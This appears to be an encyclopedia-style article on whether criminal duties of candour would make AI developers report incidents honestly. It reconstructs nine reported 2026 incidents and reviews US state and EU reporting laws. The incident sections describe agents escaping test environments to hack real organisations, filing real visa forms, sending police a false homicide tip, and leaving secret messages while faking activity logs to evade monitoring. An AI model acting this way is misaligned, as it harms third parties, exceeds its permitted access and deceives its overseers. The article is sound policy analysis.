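# Criminal duties of candour and honest incident reporting by AI developers

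## Incidents, reports and duties of candour

A duty of candour is a legal duty to disclose, truthfully and without being asked, that something has gone wrong. English hospitals owe this duty to patients they harm, and a bill before the British Parliament would impose one on public officials. A legislature could also impose one on AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models (here mainly the few that build the most capable ones), and make it a crime for them to lie about or hide a failure. It is unclear whether the threat of prosecution would produce honest reports, because it gives people a reason to disclose failures early but also a reason to avoid discovering them.

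The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents being tested at more than one developer got into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI system that acts by itself to pursue a goal, for example by running programs or filling in web forms.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. This definition combines two official ones that differ. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines incidents by harm. Its *Name it to tame it* lists injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms a "hazard" rather than an incident.

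American agencies focus instead on loss of control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator imposed. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.) An event does not qualify if an outside attacker directed the agent. It can qualify even if it affected nobody outside the developer, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A definition based only on harm would miss cases in which an agent seriously misbehaved but, by luck, hurt nobody.

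A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. For example, an agent might spend a night in a test environment that someone has left open to the internet, and never try to get out. Definitions differ on whether such events count as incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) count near misses as a kind of incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions and found that those of the OECD and the EU are based on harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm".

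The disagreement affects most of what there is to report, at least if AI resembles medicine. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. It is also unclear how to count AI incidents. One fault in a model can appear in thousands of places at once, and Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether that is one incident or thousands.

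### Why governments want reports

The developer is usually the first to know about an incident, and sometimes the only one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to share that information: other developers and officials learn how systems fail, developers who expect scrutiny have a stronger incentive to invest in safety, and policymakers can base rules on observed risks.

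These have two purposes, learning and accountability. Wei and Heim warn that one system can seldom serve both, because a reporter who expects a fine will not volunteer information that others could learn from. Accountability does seem to help on its own. They cite a study of American data-breach laws which found that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful once they had to report.

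Without a duty to report incidents, governments depend on developers' goodwill and the press. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has urged the UK government to ensure that it learns of new kinds of AI harm through incident reports rather than the news. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in British AI safety law. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents. Public counts are a poor substitute for mandatory reports, because they rise when more people notice and record incidents as well as when more things go wrong. Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Wray's *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* (2026), put documented AI incidents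 at 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

### Two duties and two crimes

A reporting duty is a legal duty to notify a named authority when a defined event occurs. The definition sets the reporting threshold, which is how serious an event must be before a developer has to report it.

A duty of candour is looser and requires more. A company or official often owes it to the people who were harmed, who are entitled to the information without having to ask the right question. In Britain, the demand for such a duty comes from the police response to a 1989 crush at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield that killed 97 Liverpool football supporters. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the crowd. According to *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026), the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or Hillsborough Law, would oblige officials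 to tell the truth about such disasters even if it damages their reputation. The House of Commons passed it in July 2026, but it was still a bill in late October, when PoliticsHome published *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinised enough* (2026).

The Hillsborough Law's duty of candour applies when public bodies deal with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, so it is narrower than candour in the everyday sense. Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough Law legislation passed in House of Commons* (2026) lists two new crimes, failing in the duty and misleading the public.

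An MP raised the idea in Parliament in November 2025, asking the government about a duty of candour that would make AI developers publish the biases they discover in their algorithms or training data. The minister replied that data protection, competition, equality and sectoral rules already apply to AI systems (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Either kind of duty can be enforced through either of two crimes. A false-information offence is giving an authority untrue or misleading information. A withholding offence is failing to give an authority information that the law requires. If only the false-information offence exists, developers risk prosecution only when they give information, so silence is safer. A withholding offence removes that advantage, but only where the law already specifies what the developer must disclose.

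Both crimes are meant to ensure that reports are honest, meaning true, complete in what matters, and made on time. A report can fail on any one of these while meeting the other two.

- Untrue: the developer writes that its agent never left the test network, and the logs show that it did.
- Incomplete: the developer describes the escape accurately and leaves out that staff had switched off the alarm the week before.
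- Late: a full and accurate account arrives three months after the developer learned of the event.

Hoefer distinguishes when an event happened, when it was detected and when others were notified. In July 2026, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Its developer noticed in late September, and the police were notified in early October. Nearly all of the delay came from slow detection, so a penalty for late reporting would hardly have reduced it.

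### Five steps and an invented case

An incident can improve safety only if someone detects it, recognises it as reportable, reports it on time, describes it truthfully and fully, and learns from it. Each of these five steps can fail, often without anyone having lied.

In a hypothetical case, a developer leaves an agent to work through a programming test over a weekend. The test environment should have no internet connection, but a technician has set it up wrongly. When the agent gets stuck, it goes online, finds a password that somebody posted by mistake, and uses it to enter another company's server and copy a file containing the answers. The other company does not notice.

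A developer can fail to report an incident without lying, because nobody there knows about it. This can happen when a test score looks good and nobody opens the logs. Such failures of detection are probably common. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that monitors which raise too many alerts wear out the staff who must check them. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that Anthropic found three earlier intrusions by its own models only when another company's incident prompted it to look back. Honesty alone would therefore not eliminate underreporting, the gap between the reportable events that happen and those that developers report.

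Suppose instead that an engineer does read the logs. She finds a faulty network setting and corrects it without considering that the law might be relevant. Or she asks the company's lawyer, who advises that there is nothing to report because the duty under the statute depends on death or injury. The lawyer may well be right. Californian officials took the same view of the best-known AI breach of 2026, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance.

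Companies can use vague rules and exemptions to evade reporting duties. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that, under vague American rules on safety defects, denied that a fault was related to safety. One of them later recalled its cars for that fault. They also describe companies that used an exemption for encrypted data to avoid reporting breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. These companies did not have to say anything false to use the exemption. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

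A developer may accept that an event is reportable but delay reporting it. It may have a respectable reason, such as finishing its investigation, or a bad one, such as getting a product launch out of the way. For the first few weeks, an outsider cannot tell which. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for serious incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and details to follow. Under such a duty, an unfinished investigation would be a much weaker reason for delay.

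Suppose an agent used someone else's password to access an external server and copied a file. If the developer reports that the agent "briefly contacted an external server", the statement is accurate, but no reader would guess that the agent had used someone else's password. If the developer states that the agent copied no data, that is a lie if its staff know about the file, but an honest mistake if the logs failed to capture the copying. Such a mistake is plausible because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, the records agents keep may not be good enough for an investigator to trace what happened, particularly where several agents work together.

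Finally, the authority could receive a prompt, true and complete report and only file it. A second developer could then make the same network mistake in the autumn, because collecting reports does not by itself teach anybody anything. There is no dishonesty at this step for a criminal court to punish.

### The argument over criminal penalties

A criminal penalty clearly applies to some of the people in this story, such as an executive who withholds the report until after the launch, or one who denies that a file was copied. The case for having a penalty starts with the risk a developer takes by disclosing an incident. A candid report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer observes that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Customers and investors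 can read it too. A developer that stays silent avoids these risks unless the incident comes to light some other way. The chance of that, the detection probability, may be low when the only good evidence is in the developer's own logs.

The law also cannot count on the victim to complain. After agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a smaller AI company, in July 2026, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI and did not sue. Slabe considers this rational for a company that depends on larger ones.

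A fine deters a company from hiding an incident only if the fine is large compared with what the company would lose by reporting. If a report would endanger a $500 million contract, a $1 million fine for hiding the incident would not deter the company, even if discovery were certain. A prison sentence is different because the executive serving it cannot pass it on to the shareholders. Slabe adds that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and allows a court to put the company on probation and order it to run a supervised compliance programme.

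However, he makes that argument about a different crime, failing to prevent harm by an AI system. For a missed reporting deadline, he would be content with regulatory liability that does not depend on anyone's state of mind. His reasoning applies fairly well to concealment, since hiding a known incident is a more deliberate wrong than having weak safeguards, but it applies poorly to reports that are merely late or clumsy. Wei and Heim offer some direct support for penalties, writing that punishing a failure to report "may be effective" where reporting is mandatory.

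The case against criminal duties is that fear of liability can discourage people from reporting and recording incidents. Wei and Heim found in their review of other industries that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law kept those reports out of court. Companies that expect litigation may also deliberately keep fewer records, which does more damage than a missing report because nobody, including the company, can then reconstruct the incident.

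Most of this evidence concerns people who feared punishment for the mishap itself. A candour offence punishes lying or staying silent afterwards, so in principle an honest engineer who has a bad incident has nothing to fear. A just culture policy follows the same reasoning, punishing recklessness and concealment but not honest error. Sceptics reply that the engineer can't be sure in advance that her report will be judged honest, because she may write it with half the facts and a prosecutor may read it years later with all of them. An offence that depends on what people knew also makes it legally risky to know about problems, so the safest course for them is to run fewer checks and put less in writing.

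How far this fear would outweigh the deterrent depends on what else the law requires. GovAI's recommendations include rules on what data developers must preserve and a trial of safe harbours, which protect those who report promptly and truthfully from some or all penalties. If the law required companies to preserve the logs, a frightened company could not lawfully keep fewer of them. A safe harbour would give the engineer a reason to send in Tuesday's half-finished report.

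## How AI developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

Press coverage and the companies' own posts show, at least roughly, when nine AI incidents of 2026 came to light. In most of them, an agent that a company was training or testing got into a computer system or used a website that the company had never meant it to touch. Four dates matter in each case: when the incident happened, when it was detected, when the victim or an authority was notified, and when the public heard. Commentators often fail to distinguish between these dates, so the same delay can be reported as one month or nearly three.

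### Hugging Face and RubyGems

OpenAI disclosed the best-known incident of the year fairly quickly. In July, several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI also published a technical report, notified the EU's AI Office, and allowed an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The AI Office found the notification insufficient and opened its own investigation.

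OpenAI's handling of RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download code, looks quite different. On 11 September, outside security researchers published an account of how OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, in part by trying to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports these details and includes confirmation from a European Commission spokesperson that OpenAI had sent no formal incident report. OpenAI also had not sent one about a German-language website that its agents had used as a makeshift discussion forum.

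If OpenAI's account of the RubyGems incident is right, there was little to disclose, but if the researchers are right, OpenAI either missed an attempted break-in for about four months or knew about it and did not disclose it. Euractiv does not establish when OpenAI first looked at the activity, and without that date nobody can tell which of the two happened.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case has the fullest timeline, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which lacked the safeguards of its public products, to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the figures. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*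 (2026), the model gained non-public access to a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's universal health system, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from the tabled documents. The break-in happened early on the morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after the Hugging Face incident prompted the company to review "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

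The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was the first to disclose the breach publicly, in New York on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI published its own account five days later.

Press reports often say OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia about the breach, from 18 June to 10 September. That count uses the American date of the break-in and the Australian date of OpenAI's email; in a single time zone, the gap is 83 days. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month, because they count from discovery. Both figures are fair, but they measure different delays. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for up to 54 days, then knew for at least 29 days before telling Services Australia. This split relies on OpenAI's statement, reported in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response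 to AI* (2026), that it learnt of the breach only in August, and outsiders cannot easily check when someone at a company first read a log.

OpenAI notified the three other Australian agencies involved: the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day after Albanese went public. It said the activity at the institute had fallen below its disclosure threshold because the access seemed consistent with public access. But its agents had also tried and failed to bypass the institute's access controls. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI did not otherwise say what its thresholds were.

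OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response, and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). OpenAI also promised technical support for the affected agencies and a taskforce of outside experts. By the end of the year, the taskforce is to propose better rules for reporting such cases (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026).

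The explanation is less convincing because, after four weeks of investigation, Services Australia received only a five-paragraph email about a "security vulnerability", with an offer of a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, but Marles said Altman did not mention the incident.

One line of the email also conflicts with what OpenAI published later. On 10 September OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". On 28 September it publicly reported that the files the model had retrieved included credentials. OpenAI may have discovered more in the meantime, or it may have used "credentials" in two senses. Nothing public shows that whoever wrote the email knew the statement was wrong. A prosecutor enforcing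 a false-information offence would still want to examine the discrepancy, and the conclusion would depend on what OpenAI's investigators had found by 10 September.

Even the basic facts of the break-in are disputed. Bot Mutiny cites an analysis by the cybersecurity news site The Record, which found that the portal allowed guest access and suggested that the files the model "wrote" may have been chart images of a kind the portal routinely generates. The analysis predates OpenAI's fuller account, so it does not address the credentials. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs.

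### Google and Anthropic

Less is public about Google's case, in which its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They do not say when Google found out, or whether it had told the three companies earlier. If it had, the companies could protect themselves, and the delay in telling the public was a less serious failure.

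Anthropic's first disclosure followed directly from OpenAI's. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began searching its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. In each incident, a Claude model was doing an exercise that involved breaking into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. Someone had wrongly left the exercise connected to the internet, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems.

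Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that two of the three organisations had not detected the activity, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

Anthropic's count of three break-ins was too low. The company had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed a batch in which the model had also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it on 9 September. By then the company had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, picked out by an automated first pass, and found nothing else as serious.

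A month later, Anthropic published a collection of lesser cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It did not name the organisations and omitted some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request. Anthropic said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer writes that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them when the problem was discovered.

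The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to write that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. After finding the case, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

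Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the delay as two months. It was actually 81 days from the tip to the notice, but Anthropic had known about the tip for only the last week or two.

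### Two reports on the same day

In the ninth case, the testing was done by Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, rather than by a developer. In October Trajectory gave several agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to access hidden material and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice got back to the real one.

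Both organisations published accounts on the same day, apparently 13 November (Neely, 2026, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*). No regulator had asked for either. Trajectory's account is unusually frank, and describes a gap in oversight that opened when a manager went on medical leave. Neely thinks each organisation was honest because it was certain the other would publish. This is plausible, since Epoch could have immediately contradicted a misleading account from Trajectory. For the same reason, the case is a poor guide to incidents the victim hasn't noticed.

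The table sets out the dates for all nine. "Not stated" means that the accounts named above do not give the date.

| Incident | Event | Detected | Victim or authority told | Made public | First disclosed by, and what prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | Not stated | Not stated | 21 July | OpenAI; prompt not stated |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Not stated | No formal report to the EU by mid-September | 11 September | Outside researchers, after their own investigation |
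| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister, after OpenAI's email |
| Google: three companies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | After nearly two months | Google, when a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April or later | By 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic, after a review prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
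| Anthropic: fourth organisation | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic, after assembling transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Not stated | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic, in a report on model behaviour |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic, in the same report; the police commented that day |
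| Trajectory Labs: Epoch AI's website | October | October, during the test | Not stated | 13 November | Trajectory and Epoch, each expecting the other to publish |

### Where the reporting failed

Late detection was the most common failure, affecting five of the nine cases: the Medicare portal, Anthropic's first three organisations, its fourth organisation, the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip. The visa applications are included by inference, since anyone who had noticed the one in May would presumably have prevented the nineteen in August. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. As far as outsiders can tell, none of these delays involved concealment.

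Only the Medicare portal case clearly involved slow notice after detection. The Gemini case may be a second, depending on when Google told the three companies. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations it found in July, so a developer can evidently send a first notice quickly when it wants to.

In two cases, doubt about whether to report affected what OpenAI disclosed. It did not send the EU a formal report on RubyGems, and it held back from telling the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Both times it concluded that its agents had mostly used public material. It may have been right, but it was judging its own conduct under a threshold it had not published.

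The accounts of four cases lacked detail in some respect. The email to Services Australia is the clearest example. The AI Office thought OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face also lacked detail. Anthropic's October report gave limited detail on both the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip, but Anthropic said that it was leaving things out and explained why, so readers could tell that the account was incomplete.

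Nobody has shown that a developer lied in any of the nine cases. The statement about credentials in the Medicare email comes closest, followed by OpenAI's disputed description of what its agents did at RubyGems.

Developers learned unevenly from the incidents. OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to find three break-ins within three days, which shows how one company's report can help another. But the pause Anthropic ordered on 23 July covered cybersecurity evaluations, and the nineteen visa applications came from a different kind of test the following month.

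On this evidence, a crime of giving false information would rarely have applied in 2026. A penalty for late notice would have mattered mainly in Australia, and only if some law there had required notice. Even a perfectly effective penalty would have removed about four of the twelve weeks between the break-in and the email. The other eight depended on how soon OpenAI searched its records. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their records on their own initiative, and a law that made such searches legally risky could have left several of these incidents undiscovered.

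### The incidents nobody disclosed

The absence of proven lies is very weak evidence of how often developers lie, because a developer that successfully hid an incident, or never looked for one, would not appear among the nine. The known cases suggest that hiding them would often have been easy. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, the Philadelphia police had a false tip in a spam folder, and Services Australia learnt of its breach from the company responsible. If Anthropic and OpenAI had stayed silent, most of these events might never have become public. Their disclosures are therefore some evidence of good faith, at least under the intense scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face incident. They do not show how the same companies would handle an incident that threatened a product launch or exposed them to prosecution.

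The nine cases are also no basis for ranking developers, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will look worse than one that searches none. Four of the cases are Anthropic's and three are OpenAI's, and both companies carried out large retrospective searches. None comes from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Those developers' models may have behaved better, or their staff may not have searched as hard.

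The list is incomplete even for the companies on it. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September, and later notified a sixth Australian government site. Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) mentions further incidents that outside researchers have attributed to agents linked to OpenAI.

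The dates give a rough idea of how much can stay hidden. When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, six of the nine cases had already begun but were not publicly known: the January break-in, the three organisations, RubyGems, the first visa application, the Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip. There is no way to tell how many similar cases are missing from the record now.

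## What the law now requires AI developers to report

The four main laws that require AI developers to report incidents rely on fines, and none makes it a crime to hide an incident. California's has been in force since January 2026, similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU's AI Act has covered the most capable models since August 2025. Their reporting thresholds are so high, or so vague, that developers probably had no legal duty to report most of the nine incidents of 2026.

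### Three American state laws

The three states use almost the same definition. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, any of these is a "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
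- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Except under the clause on deception, developers therefore do not have to report anything until somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous, which leaves almost all near misses outside the law.

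The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these clauses. They differ from California's law mainly in the deadline, the recipient and the penalty.

| Law | In force from | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
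| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

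If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

California's deadline is longer than the others and may also start later. A developer there could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating, whereas in New York and Illinois it has to report once it knows enough to believe that one has happened. No state's deadline includes the time before anyone looks for an incident. If the Medicare portal breach had been reportable, OpenAI's delay after discovering it would have exceeded all of these deadlines, but the longer delay before discovery would not have counted.

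Every developer of a frontier model has to report, but only "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face the fines. A smaller company that hid a reportable incident would break the law without risking any penalty under it.

The reports are also confidential. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page gives developers a private channel for submitting them, and all three laws exempt them from public records requests. Officials will publish only anonymised summaries, the first due in California in January 2027. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim, so they create reporting duties but no duty of candour. California does make hacked companies disclose data breaches, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out, but it places no equivalent obligation on the company whose model did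 the hacking.

### What the states do about false statements

All three laws forbid a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so the ban covers careless statements made honestly as well as lies.

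However, its subject matter is narrow. Even if OpenAI had sent its Medicare email to a Californian official, the disputed line about credentials would be hard to describe as a statement about the risk of fifty deaths. A developer that filed a false report of a reportable incident might be liable for failing to report "as required", but the statutes do not settle this. Illinois does set a specific penalty of $1,000 a day for leaving false information uncorrected in the registration form that lists a developer's owners and contacts.

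The early enforcement dispute in California was about whether a developer had followed its safety framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3 Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought this especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to follow its own voluntary safety plan and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

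Legislators narrowed these laws deliberately. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, changes to SB 53 before it passed limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", added the good-faith exception, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also narrowed its RAISE Act. The law firm Willkie (2025) describes an earlier text that would have covered any incident giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, narrower version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July, in the middle of the incidents, with a law modelled largely on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's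 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

An early version of California's SB 1047 would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, removed that provision before the final vote, leaving only civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable in California?

California officials decided that the hack was not reportable. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

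They were right about most of the definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt or to have taken OpenAI's weights, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The clause on deception is less clear. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring.

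On the most natural reading, SB 53's exclusion for certain evaluations does not cover the one OpenAI was running, although KQED reports that it expressly does. The law excludes an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well its models could hack, and did not ask them to leave the test environment or falsify records.

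The agents' deception would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk". It arguably did, because SB 53 lists both autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen. But stealing test answers from one company falls far short of causing a billion dollars of damage. In the reported remarks, Snow does not explain which words of the definition were decisive.

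A definition this uncertain would make it hard to prosecute a developer for withholding an incident. If California had made it a crime to hide a critical safety incident, OpenAI could have defended its silence by pointing out that the state's own officials thought there was nothing to report. The deadline would also have been hard to enforce, because it depends on when OpenAI discovered the incident. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, but the agreement governing the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July and barred them from examining how well OpenAI had responded.

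The RubyGems incident is further below the reporting threshold. Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers describe an injury or agents deceiving OpenAI, so SB 53 probably did not require a report even if the researchers' account is entirely correct.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. Some legislators doubt that the law is working at all. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack.

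OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but it has since asked California for a lower reporting threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the August proposal, which would extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, and the Medicare breach probably would, since the agent retrieved credentials. The visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police would not, because the agents only filled in public forms. The monitoring requirement may be more useful than the new definition, because late detection was the most common failure in 2026. Politico, which first reported the request,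 doubted that legislators could act on it before their session ended.

Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats". The statute requires an annual review with recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not on the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The EU's broader duty

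The AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

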